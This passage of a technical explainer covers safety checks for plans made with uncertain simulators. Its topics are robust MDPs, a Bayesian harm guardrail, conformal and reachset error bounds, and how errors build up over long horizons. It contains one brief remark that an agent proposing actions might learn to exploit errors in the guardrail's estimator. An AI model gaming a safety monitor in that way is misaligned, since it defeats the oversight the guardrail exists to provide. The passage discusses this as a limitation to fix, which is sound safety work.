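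If the equipment responded instantly, the same mistake would exaggerate the risk. A single low draw would be enough to cross the limit, and with a new draw every minute, at least one in an hour would almost certainly be low enough.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) proves a general version of this result for models that specify the probability of moving from each state to every other. If the simulator redraws those probabilities independently at every step, the outcomes have exactly the same distribution as if it had used the average probabilities throughout, so they don't reflect the uncertainty about the model.

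Kong and colleagues define a simulator that avoids the error by drawing the uncertain parameters once per run and holding them fixed while random disturbances vary. Some planners use a neural network as the simulator, which has no physical coefficient to draw. *World Models* (2026) describes planners that train several networks, because a single network tends to be overconfident beyond its training data, and treat disagreement among them as a sign that the planner has moved beyond that data. Switching between the networks at every step of a run could average out their differences in the same way.

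### Planning against the worst model

A planner can also take the uncertainty into account while it chooses its actions, before any check. Researchers often describe the planning problem as a Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. Each step earns a reward, and the planner looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total. A robust Markov decision process replaces the single set of transition probabilities P with a collection U of plausible ones, and looks for the policy π that does best against the worst of them:

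max over π of [ min over P in U of R(π, P) ]

R is the expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. According to *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026), researchers have studied such problems since the 1970s. If the true model is in U, the policy earns, on average, at least its calculated worst-case total. If U contains the true model with 95% probability, this guarantee holds with at least 95% probability.

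Finding the worst model can be very hard. Grand-Clément shows that even for one given policy, the problem is NP-hard for general collections, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. Most work therefore assumes rectangularity, which means that an imaginary adversary can choose the worst probabilities for each state and action separately, regardless of the choices made elsewhere. The planner can then work out the value v of each state from the values of the states that may follow:

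v(s) = max over a of [ min over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s′) × (r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′)) ]

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, r is the reward, and γ is a discount factor below 1. A computer can solve this by repeating the calculation until the values stop changing.

Rectangularity is too cautious when one unknown quantity affects many states. Suppose a plan puts a heavy load on a cooler by day and a light one at night, and is allowed at most a 5% chance of failure. If the cooler's coefficient is low, the plan has a 4% chance of overheating by day and no risk at night. If it is high, the plan has a 4% chance of overcooling at night and no risk by day. The coefficient is the same day and night, so the chance of failure is at most 4% and the plan should pass. A rectangular calculation combines a low coefficient by day with a high one at night, which gives a 7.8% chance of failure, so the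 plan is rejected.

In effect, the calculation treats a fixed coefficient as one that can change to its worst value at every step. Grand-Clément proves that the worst result under the rectangular version of the collection is the same as when an adversary may choose new probabilities after seeing each state and action. Letting an adversary redraw the probabilities can add up risks that could never occur together, unlike redrawing at random, which can average the risk away.

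One weaker form of rectangularity lets the adversary choose separately for each state but not for each action, and another ties all the probabilities to a few shared factors. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) presents both as responses to overly conservative policies. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) notes that restricting the adversary makes the result less conservative but the problem harder to solve.

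A rectangular calculation can also leave out the value of learning. Grand-Clément gives an example with two actions, where one always leads to a good state and the other to a bad one, but the planner does not know which action is good. Without memory, the planner can do no better than choose at random every time, but with memory it can choose at random once and use the result to choose correctly from then on. This works only if the model stays fixed, because an adversary that could change it at every step would make the first result useless.

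*Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (2026) uses this by predicting, before the system moves, how much a planned course would narrow the range of possible parameters. Engineers can do the same for the cooler. If the thermometer is accurate to within 2 °C and the true coefficient is 0.90, an error-free reading at 20 kW leaves every value from 0.83 to 0.99 possible. An error-free reading at 60 kW narrows the range to 0.87 to 0.93, and the temperature at that load, 86.7 °C, is still well below the limit.

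The choice of acceptance rule also affects how hard it is to find the best policy. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) reports that step-by-step calculation can solve robust problems that have a suitable structure, such as rectangularity. Finding the best policy under a probability limit is NP-hard, and so is maximising the average over several fixed models. The difficulty for tail averages is still unknown. But a simulation check only has to judge a proposed plan, and 59 runs can do that for a probability limit, however large the plant is.

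### Rejecting an action on a plausible hypothesis

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a rule that falls between averaging over theories and assuming the worst case. They describe a committee whose members each hold a different theory of the world, one of which is correct. If the members vote on whether an action is harmful, the majority may outvote the one who is right. Relying on the most pessimistic member avoids this, but a very implausible theory could then block every action. Their rule therefore considers only theories that are plausible enough given the data.

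The rule ranks the theories by posterior probability. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. It then rejects the action if any remaining theory predicts a chance of harm above a threshold C. Bengio and colleagues prove that if

α < δ × (prior probability of the true theory),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true chance of harm never exceeds the highest chance predicted by the remaining theories. This holds for every action and at every moment, even if the planner's own choices determine which data it collects.

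To apply the rule to the cooler, suppose engineers consider seven coefficients from 0.85 to 1.15 in steps of 0.05, with prior probabilities that follow the bell curve. The true value of 0.90 has a prior probability of 5.4%, and 0.85 has 0.44%. For 95% confidence, α must be below 0.05 × 0.054, or 0.0027. At first the rule keeps all seven values. The most pessimistic is 0.85, so the rule accepts at most 76.5 kW, the same as the worst case over three standard deviations.

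The engineers then run the 60 kW test, and the thermometer happens to show exactly the right temperature. The probability that the true value is 0.85 is still 0.5%, so the limit does not change. After a second identical reading, that probability falls to 0.08%, and the rule drops 0.85. The most pessimistic remaining value is 0.90, which allows 81 kW, exactly what the cooler can handle.

In practice, nobody knows which theory is true, so nobody knows its prior probability or how small α must be. If the guarantee must also hold for a cooler whose true coefficient is 0.85, α must be below 0.00022, and the limit rises to 81 kW only after a third reading. A finer list of coefficients gives each one a smaller prior probability, so α must be even smaller.

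The proof also requires the true theory to be on the list. If the true coefficient were 0.88, repeated tests would make 0.90 look more and more certain, because it fits best of the listed values. The rule would then accept 81 kW, and the equipment would reach 112 °C. Structural error causes the same problem, because it means that no theory on the list is correct.

The rule does help when two theories fit the data equally well. For example, the heat meter could be accurate and the coefficient 0.947, or the meter could read 5% too high and the coefficient could be 0.90. More tests with the same meter can't distinguish between these theories, so if the second one started with enough weight, the rule keeps it and rejects the 85 kW move planned for after the repair.

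Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler result for independent observations from a fixed source. It uses the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted chance of harm. With enough data, that theory's prediction is at least as high as the true chance of harm, but the result does not specify how much data this takes. A planner that chooses its own actions usually does not produce independent observations.

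They tested the rules on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers, which exploded if a reward exceeded a threshold. The agent knew some features of each lever but had to learn how they affected the rewards. Each game lasted up to 25 turns, and a guardrail could forbid any lever that looked too dangerous. With a very small α, the new rule forbade almost everything, so there were few explosions but also little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely intervened and the machine often exploded. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that simply averaged the chance of harm over the posterior, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The experiment gives little reason to prefer the new rule to a plain average, except where a proven bound is worth losing many useful actions.

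Even a guardrail given the true theory allowed many explosions when C was 10%. If every action had a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one within 25 turns would be 93%.

Bengio and colleagues list several problems to solve before the rule could protect a real system. It needs a limit on how often it blocks harmless actions, and a fast way to estimate the posterior and search it for dangerous theories. A neural network would probably have to make these estimates, and the agent proposing the actions might learn to exploit the network's errors.

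## Bounding the remaining error with real-world trials

A check that samples the cooler's coefficient accounts for uncertainty in the coefficient, but not for a mechanism the formula leaves out. Engineers can account for both by measuring residuals in trials on the real system and calculating a bound that a new residual is unlikely to exceed. The check then adds this bound to each prediction before comparing it with the limit. The bound covers every cause of mismatch present in the trials, including causes nobody has identified.

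| Method | Data needed | What it gives | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest error | N independent trials | the largest error seen | covers a share 1 − ε of new trials, with confidence 1 − (1 − ε)^N |
| Conformal prediction | n trials comparable with the new one | one of the larger errors, chosen by rank | covers a new trial with a chosen probability, on average |
| Simulation-gap function | tests on a grid of states and actions | a separate bound for each state and action | covers the whole range of the grid, if the error changes smoothly enough |
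| Reachset conformance | n recorded runs | a model with d ranges, wide enough to contain every run | contains a new run with probability at least 1 − d ÷ (n + 1), on average |

### The largest error in a set of trials

Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, measure the error over a single step. They record the real system's state, apply an action, and compare the next state with the simulator's prediction. After N such trials, the bound is the largest error so far:

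Λ_N = max |real next state − predicted next state|

With confidence 1 − (1 − ε)^N, at least a fraction 1 − ε of new trials will have an error no larger than Λ_N. This is the same calculation as the 59-run rule, with measured errors in place of simulated outcomes. The measured trials must be independent and come from the same distribution as the new ones.

Akella and colleagues tested the method on small wheeled robots at the Robotarium, a Georgia Tech laboratory that researchers can use remotely, and on a four-legged walking robot. The simulator for both was a unicycle model, which treats the robot as a point that moves in the direction it faces and turns at the commanded rate. The model leaves out mass, friction and legs. For each trial, the researchers sent the robot to a random place and gave it a random command. They held each command for a second or more so that the next trial would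 start almost independently of the last.

On the Robotarium, the largest error in 600 trials was 0.198, which gives 95% confidence that at least 99.5% of new trials will have an error no larger than that. The bound held on the full set of 2,400 observations, where 0.198 was above the 99.5th percentile. For the walking robot, 100 trials supported a bound for 97% of new trials.

The figure of 0.198 combines position errors in metres with heading errors in radians. If a model may be wrong by that much in any direction, a simulated robot can jump almost 20 cm in a step, while the real one can drive less than 7 mm in the same time.

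The researchers then added a random error of up to Λ_N to every step of the simulation and looked for controllers that could still steer around obstacles to a goal. They accepted a controller once the simulated trials showed, with 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 99%. All 40 real runs on the Robotarium and all 10 real runs of the walking robot succeeded.

By the same arithmetic, those runs alone support a success rate of at least 93% for the Robotarium and 74% for the walking robot, at 95% confidence. Showing 99% on hardware alone would take 299 successful runs in a row, so the 99% figure depends on the simulation.

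The weakest point is how that simulation used the bound. At every step, it drew a new error uniformly at random from all errors up to Λ_N, but real errors often persist in one direction. If one wheel is slightly smaller than the other, for example, the robot always pulls to the same side. A robot that drifts 1 cm to the left at every step is a metre off course after 100 steps. Errors drawn independently and uniformly between 1 cm left and 1 cm right mostly cancel, and their sum after 100 steps has a standard deviation of only 6 cm. The simulation would practically never produce the metre of drift, although each step of that drift is within the bound.

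The mistake resembles redrawing a cooler's coefficient at every time step. The one-step bound remains valid because it limits only the size of an error, not its pattern. But no theorem guarantees that the 99% from the simulation with random errors also holds for the real robot. The hardware runs may have succeeded because the controllers kept measuring and correcting their position, or because the 0.198 bound was so loose.

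### Ranking the errors

Conformal prediction also starts from a list of measured errors, but lets engineers choose how many of the largest to leave out. Suppose a manufacturer has records of nineteen coolers of the same type as the standby cooler. All of them carried 85 kW, on equipment that can stand more than 110 °C. The simulator predicts 105 °C for each. The residuals, in order, are

−6.6, −5.0, −4.3, −3.3, −2.9, −2.1, −1.7, −1.0, −0.6, 0.1, 0.4, 1.2, 1.6, 2.4, 2.8, 3.8, 4.6, 5.9 and 7.5 °C.

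The engineers first choose α, the share of new cases that may exceed the bound, say 10%. They then take the residual with rank

(n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up,

counting from the smallest. Here that is 20 × 0.9 = 18, and the eighteenth residual is 5.9 °C. The check adds it to the prediction, gets 110.9 °C and rejects the move.

*Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada, 2026) explains why the rule works. If nothing sets a twentieth cooler apart from the other nineteen, its residual is equally likely to hold any rank among the twenty. The chance that it is no larger than the eighteenth-smallest of the nineteen is therefore at least 18 in 20. This is true however bad the simulator is, though a bad simulator will lead to a large bound. For 99%, the rule would require the twentieth-smallest of nineteen residuals,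 which does not exist, and the engineers would need at least 99 coolers.

The rule relies on exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old and new cases would not change their joint probabilities. This assumption is slightly weaker than independence, but it fails if the coolers are getting older or the new one comes from a different factory.

The guarantee also applies to a cooler picked at random from the family. The standby cooler, whose true coefficient is 0.90, has a residual of 9.4 °C at 85 kW, so it is an exception every time it carries that load. To get a guarantee about this cooler, engineers need trials on it under the range of conditions in which it will run.

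Even for the family, 90% is only an average. A set of nineteen may happen to contain unusually good coolers, which would make the bound too small. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak, 2026) describes this variation. The share of coolers that the bound covers follows a Beta distribution, here with parameters 18 and 2. There is an 8% chance that the share is below 80%, and engineers who want 95% confidence can claim only that the bound covers at least 77% of coolers.

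If they use the largest residual, 7.5 °C, they can claim 85% at the same confidence. Akella and colleagues' formula gives the same answer because their method is equivalent to always choosing the largest residual. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023) proves a more general link between conformal prediction and scenario optimisation, the theory that Akella and colleagues used.

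Engineers must choose α before they see the data. If an α of 10% led to a rejection, they might be tempted to switch to 15%, where the rule gives the seventeenth residual, 4.6 °C, and the move passes at 109.6 °C. If they had fixed 15% in advance, they could claim with 95% confidence that the bound covers at least 70% of coolers. Dietrich and colleagues show how to correct for a choice made afterwards, by dividing the permitted 5% chance of error equally among all the possible counts of exceptions. With that correction, the engineers could claim only that the bound covers at least 57% of coolers.

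A simpler approach, which Dietrich and colleagues call the holdout method, is to fix the bound first and then count the exceptions. The 85 kW move has a safety margin of 5 °C, and two of the nineteen coolers exceeded it. By the same binomial arithmetic, we can be 95% confident that at least 70% of such coolers can take the load safely.

Successive errors within one run are rarely exchangeable, because the temperature at one minute depends on the temperature the minute before. *Control Barrier--Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) avoids this problem by treating each whole run as one case with a single score. Errors within a run can then depend on each other in any way, but nineteen runs count as only nineteen cases, however many readings each contains.

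### Allowing for a shift in conditions

Chenni and colleagues tested conformal prediction in a case where exchangeability fails. A neural network located points on a spacecraft in an image, and conformal prediction used those points to produce a set of possible positions and orientations. The researchers calibrated the method on computer-generated images and tested it on real ones. On up to 43.5% of the real images, the method returned a plausible set that did not contain the true position and orientation, and nothing in the output indicated the error.

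The researchers then used a second neural network to make the computer-generated images look like the real ones, without moving the spacecraft, and repeated the calibration. This cut the silent failures to at most 3.3%, and the sets again covered the promised share of cases when that share was 90% or lower. The researchers needed real images from the new conditions to train the second network, but they did not need to know the spacecraft's true position in those images.

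Other methods allow for a limited shift in conditions. If the new conditions change the probability of any group of errors by at most 5 percentage points, a bound that covered 90% of cases under the old conditions covers at least 85% under the new ones. Engineers who need 90% can aim for 95% on the old data, which raises the bound for the nineteen coolers from 5.9 °C to 7.5 °C. *When Environments Shift* (2026) develops a robust version of conformal prediction for planners that must avoid other moving agents, whose behaviour may change with traffic density or visibility.

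*Safety Beyond the Training Data* (2026) gives more weight to trials in which the state and action were close to the proposed ones. This weighting limits the loss of coverage if the error distribution changes only gradually across states and actions. But if the weighting is too narrow, too few trials count and the bound can become infinite.

The shift can also come from the controller. According to *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026), a bound calibrated with one controller does not directly apply to an updated one, because the updated controller takes the system through different states. The paper's method adds an offset that depends on how much the controller has changed.

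All these allowances require a figure for how far or how fast the errors can shift. Trials under the old conditions can provide an estimate, but they cannot confirm that it holds under new conditions.

### Bounds that vary with state and action

A single bound for all conditions has to be large enough for the worst of them, so it is too cautious elsewhere. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2024), in *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps*, replace it with a simulation-gap function, which gives a separate bound for each state x and action u:

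γ(x, u) = g(x, u) + L × h

Engineers test every available action at each state on a grid. The fitted function g is at least as large as the error at every tested point. The second term covers the states in between. No state is further than h from a tested one, and the Lipschitz constant L limits how fast the error and the fitted function can change from one state to another.

For the standby cooler, the error depends only on the load. Suppose engineers test it at 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80 kW, with perfect instruments. The error and the fitted function each grow by 0.11 °C per kilowatt, so L is 0.22. No load up to 90 kW is more than 10 kW from a tested one, so the second term is 0.22 × 10 = 2.2 °C.

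If the same cooler serves equipment with a limit of 60 °C, it can safely take 36 kW. A check that adds the largest error from the five tests, 8.9 °C, to every prediction accepts at most 31 kW. With the simulation-gap function, the check accepts up to 34 kW, because errors are smaller at light loads. For equipment with a limit of 110 °C, the function allows up to 79 kW, just below the true capacity of 81 kW.

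The guarantee that Sangeerth and colleagues describe as 100% correct depends on L, which they estimate from a finite number of tests. Those tests can miss a sharp local change in the error. For example, if a pump vibrates only near one speed, the error may rise and fall again between two neighbouring test speeds.

The method also needs a very large number of tests. The 2024 experiments used a pendulum with a motor. As the spacing h fell from 0.0110 to 0.0056 and then to 0.0022, the largest bound on the error in angular velocity fell from 0.203 to 0.066 and then to 0.056 radians per second. At the middle spacing, L × h was 0.041, so most of the bound was an allowance for untested states. With 25 motor settings, covering the whole range of states at the finest spacing takes more than 650,000 one-step tests, and each additional state variable multiplies that number.

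Few real machines could go through so many tests, so Sangeerth and colleagues ran them in PyBullet, a detailed physics simulator. For a second system, a small wheeled robot called TurtleBot, they used another simulator, Gazebo. They therefore measured the gap between a simple mathematical model and a better simulator. When they designed controllers on the simple model alone, the pendulum left its permitted range and the robot hit an obstacle in the detailed simulators. Both problems disappeared when the design included the simulation-gap function. The result carries over to a real robot only as far as the detailed simulator is accurate, so anyone checking a plan by simulation most needs to know that simulator's error.

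Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, extend the method to simulators with random behaviour. They saw the need for this when the earlier TurtleBot controller collided 44 times in 1,000 runs from one starting point with random variation switched on. The new method repeats each test many times and bounds the difference between the average outcome and the simple model's prediction. It assumes smoothness and a known limit on the variance of the outcomes. A controller designed with the new method had no collisions in 1,000 runs.

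That is good evidence that, from the starting point tested, the collision rate in the simulator is below 0.3%, at 95% confidence. The theorem's guarantee is weaker because it covers only the average. A robot whose average path passes safely between two obstacles may still hit one of them on many runs.

The stated probability of 95.95% for the average path is also doubtful. It relies on Chebyshev's inequality, which limits the probability that an average of repeated tests is far from the true average. The inequality applies to one state and action at a time, but the bound must hold at all the grid points together, which the proof does not account for. The published settings do not reproduce the figure either. With a variance limit of 0.007, a tolerance of 0.01 and 1,000 repetitions, the method's formula gives a 7% chance of error, but the calculation uses 0.28%. Sangeerth and colleagues leave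 measuring the gap on real-world data to future work.

### Widening the model until it contains the data

Engineers can also build the allowance for error into the simulator by replacing some of its fixed numbers with ranges. The simulator then predicts a set of possible values for each moment, called the reachable set, instead of a single value. A model is reachset conformant if, at every moment, its reachable set contains everything the real system could do. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) states that a finite number of measurements can never prove this in general. In practice, engineers check that the sets contain every measurement they have.

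*Guarantees for Real Robotic Systems* (2021) looks for the smallest reachable sets that contain all the measurements, because a model wide enough to contain any measurement would make the check reject every plan.

In *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026) applied the method to a car brake on a test bench. They started with an ordinary model of the hydraulic pressure and braking torque, then added six uncertain terms, for example to the pressure build-up, the friction and the sensor readings. They found the smallest ranges for these terms that were consistent with the data by solving a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem.

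Each of the eight tests lasted 1.5 seconds, with the brake hot or cold, wet or dry, and in one case corroded. The model was built from six of the tests and also contained the results of the other two.

The statistical guarantee for such a small experiment is very weak. If the computer fits d ranges to n runs, the model contains a new run with an average probability of at least

1 − d ÷ (n + 1).

*Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (2025) derives the same expression from conformal prediction. For six ranges and six tests, the expression gives 1 − 6/7, or 14%, and reaching 95% would take 119 tests. All eight tests used the same braking command, and Lützow, Urbano and colleagues say that a useful guarantee would need considerably more tests, with different commands as well as different conditions.

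Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, used a larger set of measurements, from an industrial robot arm. They built models from 200 recorded movements, each half a second long, and repeated this with 50 different selections. With seven ranges, the formula guarantees that the reachable sets will contain at least 96.5% of new movements on average, and they contained about 98%.

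They also compared their method with conformal prediction, which holds back some data to calibrate the size of the ranges. On a simulated quadrotor drone, again with 200 runs, models fitted to all the data covered at least 90% of new runs in all 50 repetitions. When some runs were held back, coverage fell below 90% in up to 12 of the 50. Average coverage was similar, but a plant has only one set of data, so the average does not guarantee its coverage.

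A model can contain every measured value at every moment and still be unable to reproduce the whole run. In the same study, the reachset-conformant models of the pendulum and the drone reproduced none of the new runs in full. This matters for rules about the order of events, such as one that forbids an alarm from returning after it has cleared, but not for a simple temperature limit, where the check is only whether the temperature can exceed the limit at some moment. Rules about order need trace conformance, a stricter property that requires the model to be able to reproduce each complete run. Trace-conformant models of the pendulum and the drone had reachable sets of almost the same size and reproduced about 97% of new runs.

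### Conditions outside the trials

All these guarantees apply only to conditions like those in the trials. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff state that theirs does not hold when operating conditions change. If engineers choose tests that push a system hard, the guarantee covers that mix of tests, not ordinary operation.

A small change to a real system can take its behaviour outside the model's reachable set. After the first brake tests, Lützow, Urbano and colleagues doubled one setting in the pressure controller and ran the brake again. The pressure rose faster, and part of it was outside the reachable set between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds. They widened the ranges to include the new run, which made the model consistent with all the data again, but only one test came from the modified brake. When there are no data after a change, they recommend widening the ranges by engineering judgement, and note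 that this carries no statistical guarantee.

Beyond the tested range, the bound also depends on where in the model engineers include the uncertainty. Suppose they have tested the standby cooler only at 20, 40 and 60 kW, where the errors were 2.2, 4.4 and 6.7 °C. They could add up to 6.7 °C to the predicted temperature, or they could let the coefficient lie anywhere between 0.90 and 1.00. Both models cover all three measurements. At 83 kW, the first predicts at most 109.7 °C, so engineers would accept the load, while the second predicts up to 112.2 °C, so they would reject it. The second model is right, but engineers could not have known that from the three tests alone.

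Even inside the tested range, a planner may often choose conditions that were rare in the trials. If sharp turns at full speed made up 1% of the random trials on the Robotarium, the bound could fail for half of them and still hold for 99.5% of trials overall.

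## Extending an error bound over a whole plan

Akella and colleagues measured an error bound of 0.198 on the Robotarium's wheeled robots. It covers a single step of about a thirtieth of a second, but their simulated tasks ran for up to 200 steps. After the first step, the simulator starts from its previous, slightly wrong prediction instead of the robot's real position, so a check needs a bound on the error that has built up by each point in the plan.

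### How errors build up

Let e_k be the distance between the simulated and real states after k steps under the same actions, and let ε be the bound on the error of one step. Then

e_(k+1) ≤ L × e_k + ε

*Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) derives the bound using a third state, the one the simulator would have predicted from the real state. By the definition of ε, this state is at most ε from the next real state. It is also at most L × e_k from the simulator's actual prediction, because L is the largest factor by which one step can multiply the distance between two states. The total error is therefore at most ε + L × e_k.

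If the simulator starts from the right state, applying the rule k times gives

e_k ≤ ε × (1 + L + L² + … + L^(k−1))

The table shows this bound for ε = 0.1.

| Steps | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 1.59 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 2.00 | 5.73 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 5.00 | 116 |

When L is 0.9, the error never exceeds 0.1 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 1, however long the plan is. *SJEPA* (2026) shows that an error e_0 in the starting state adds L^k × e_0 to the bound after k steps. If the simulator starts 0.5 away from the real state, this adds 1.30 after ten steps when L is 1.1, but only 0.17 when L is 0.9.

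L describes how the difference between two copies of a system changes over one step when they start in slightly different states and receive the same action. Two identical coolers under the same load end up at the same temperature even if one starts hotter, so L is below 1. Two tanks with equal inflow and outflow keep whatever difference in level they started with, so L is 1. L is above 1 for a pole balanced on end, or for a reactor where extra heat speeds up the reaction, which produces more heat. L also depends on the step length. The equipment on the standby cooler closes 63% of the gap to its final temperature every 30 minutes, so L is about 0.37 for a half-hour step and 0.967 for a one-minute step.

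At 85 kW, the simulator with a coefficient of 1.00 is wrong by only 0.31 °C per one-minute step. A one-minute test using a thermometer with a random error of 1.85 °C would hardly reveal that. But the errors are all in the same direction and build up to 0.31 ÷ (1 − 0.967), or 9.4 °C, which is the full difference between the predicted 105 °C and the real 114.4 °C.

Engineers can use either the simulator's L or the real system's. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) showed how much the simulator's L matters for errors over several steps, while *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the real system's. The simulator's L is easier to find because engineers have the simulator's equations. But if they use it, the one-step bound must hold at every state the real system visits, including states the simulator never predicts.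 An L calculated from the western grid's 1996 planning model would have been reassuring because the swings died out in that model, but the one-step bound would have failed as the real swings grew.

The rule is often far too pessimistic, because it assumes that every error is as large as possible and pushes in the same direction. For the Robotarium, even with L = 1, a bound of 0.198 per step adds up to 3.2 after 16 steps. The arena is 3.2 metres long, so if the whole error were in position, the bound would allow the robot to be anywhere along the arena's length after about half a second.

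### From one step to 200

The Robotarium bound also has exceptions, since up to 0.5% of steps may exceed it. If the steps are independent, the chance that at least one of 200 does so is

1 − 0.995^200 = 63%

If the steps are not independent, the chance of at least one exception in a run can be anywhere from 0.5%, when the exceptions all fall in the same few runs, to 100%, when each run has one. A single exception need not cause a crash, but the guarantee no longer holds for the rest of that run.

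To keep the chance of exceeding the error bound below 5% over 200 steps, without assuming that errors at different steps are independent, engineers need a bound that at most 0.025% of steps exceed. Finding one with the largest-error method at 95% confidence takes about 12,000 one-step trials. They could instead record 59 complete 200-step runs and use the largest error in any of them as the bound. With 95% confidence, at least 95% of new runs would stay within that bound.

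The 59 runs contain 11,800 steps, so the robots would do about the same amount of driving either way. The complete runs usually give a much more useful bound, because they measure the accumulated error directly, including the effect of any errors that cancel or that the controller corrects, and engineers don't have to estimate L or assume the worst at every step. But this bound applies only to the same controller and to plans like those in the recorded runs, whereas engineers can reuse a one-step bound for other plans that keep to the conditions of the trials.

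Engineers can also avoid the build-up by training a model that predicts the state after K steps in one calculation. *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) points out that such a model never takes its own predictions as input, so engineers can measure its error at the end of the plan as a single quantity. The advantage is largest when L is above 1. When L is below 1, step-by-step errors grow less, and only an experiment can show which kind of model is better. A model that predicts only the final state also can't show whether the system crossed a limit on the way.

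If a single bound covers all states and actions at once, the chance that it is wrong applies once to the whole run and does not grow with each step. The simulation-gap function of Sangeerth and colleagues is meant to work this way. But their version for random simulators bounds only the error in the average next state, and the average state at one step may not be enough to predict the average at the next. Suppose a robot is equally likely to be heading 60° to the left or 60° to the right. Its average heading is straight ahead, so a model that starts from the average state moves it forward a full step, while the real average progress is only half a step. The one-step bound on averages therefore does not by itself guarantee a bound on the error in the average path over a whole plan.

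### The simulation lemma

A similar question arises when the simulator predicts probabilities instead of a single course. Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, answered it with a result known as the simulation lemma. The real system and the simulator are two Markov decision processes with the same N states. Every transition probability and every expected reward in the simulator is within α of the real one. T is the number of steps, and G is the largest return, or overall reward, that any course of T steps can earn. If α is at most of the order of

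(d ÷ (N × T × G))²

then the expected return of a policy differs by at most d between the simulator and the real system. (For returns without discounting, this covers policies whose average reward settles within about T steps.) A simulation check can count a return of 1 if the system stays within its limits and 0 if it doesn't, so that the expected return is the probability of staying safe.

The proof divides the possible courses into two groups. Courses in the first group include at least one very unlikely transition, with a probability of at most β. The chance of meeting such a transition within T steps is at most β × N × T, so these courses can change the return only slightly. On all other courses, every transition has a probability above β, so an error of α changes that probability by a factor of at most 1 ± α/β. Over T steps, the probability of the whole course changes by at most that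 factor to the power T. Setting β to the square root of α keeps both effects small, which is why the lemma contains a square.

With 100 states, 200 steps and a tolerance of 5 percentage points, α can be at most about 6 parts in a trillion, before accounting for the constant that the formula leaves out. Doubling the horizon makes the permitted α at least four times smaller.

Later versions of the bound do not depend on the number of states. They define the one-step error p as the largest difference between any event's probability in the simulator and in the real system one step ahead. According to *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026), after H steps the two probabilities of any event differ by at most H × p, or by 1 if that is smaller. With p at 0.5% and H at 200, the bound is 1, which is uninformative because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

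Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found that the usual proof counts the same probability more than once. At each step, the simulator and the real system keep at least a fraction 1 − p of the probability they still share. After H steps they share at least (1 − p)^H, so their probabilities for any outcome differ by at most 1 − (1 − p)^H. For 200 steps with p = 0.5%, this bound is again 63%.

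The difference is larger when the system earns a reward at every step, because an early error can affect all later rewards. The older bound then grows roughly with the square of the horizon. If each of 200 steps earns a reward of up to 1, the highest possible total is 200.

| One-step error p | Older bound on the error in the total | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99.5 | 73.4 |
| 2% | 398 | 151 |

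The older bound of 398 is useless, since the total cannot be wrong by more than 200. Lobel and Parr also prove that nobody can improve their bound without knowing more about the system. In their example, the real system stays in a good state forever, but the simulator has a small chance at each step of moving to a bad state and staying there. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that further improvement has to come from how developers train the simulator, not from a better proof.

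Even the best version of the lemma is uninformative for many physical systems. One reason is that p ignores how far apart two outcomes are. If a cooler always reaches exactly 100 °C and the simulator always predicts 100.001 °C, the two never agree, so p is 1 and the lemma rules out no error, however large. The lemma also allows for systems that never recover from an error, whereas the effect of a cooler's past temperature gradually fades. The rule with L accounts for both distance and recovery, so it is usually the better choice for temperatures, pressures and positions.

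### Feedback that shrinks the error

A controller can reduce L by measuring how far the real system is from the plan and pushing it back toward the plan. Suppose a deviation grows by a factor of 1.1 per step without correction. If the controller cancels 0.2 of every unit of deviation, the factor falls to 0.9, and the largest possible error after ten steps falls from 1.59 to 0.65.

Engineers can count on this improvement only if they include the controller when they calculate L. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) gives a general formula in which a controller that reacts to the state always increases the growth factor. The formula uses only the strength of the reaction, not its direction, so it must also cover a controller that pushes the wrong way. Here it gives 1.1 × (1 + 0.2) = 1.32, and the bound after ten steps becomes 4.7, seven times the true bound.

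Feedback also works only while the controller can still adjust the system. When a valve is already fully open, as in the fouled reactor from *From Detection to Action*, the controller cannot correct anything and the factor returns to its original value. A faulty sensor will make the controller push the system away from the plan.

### Tubes around the plan

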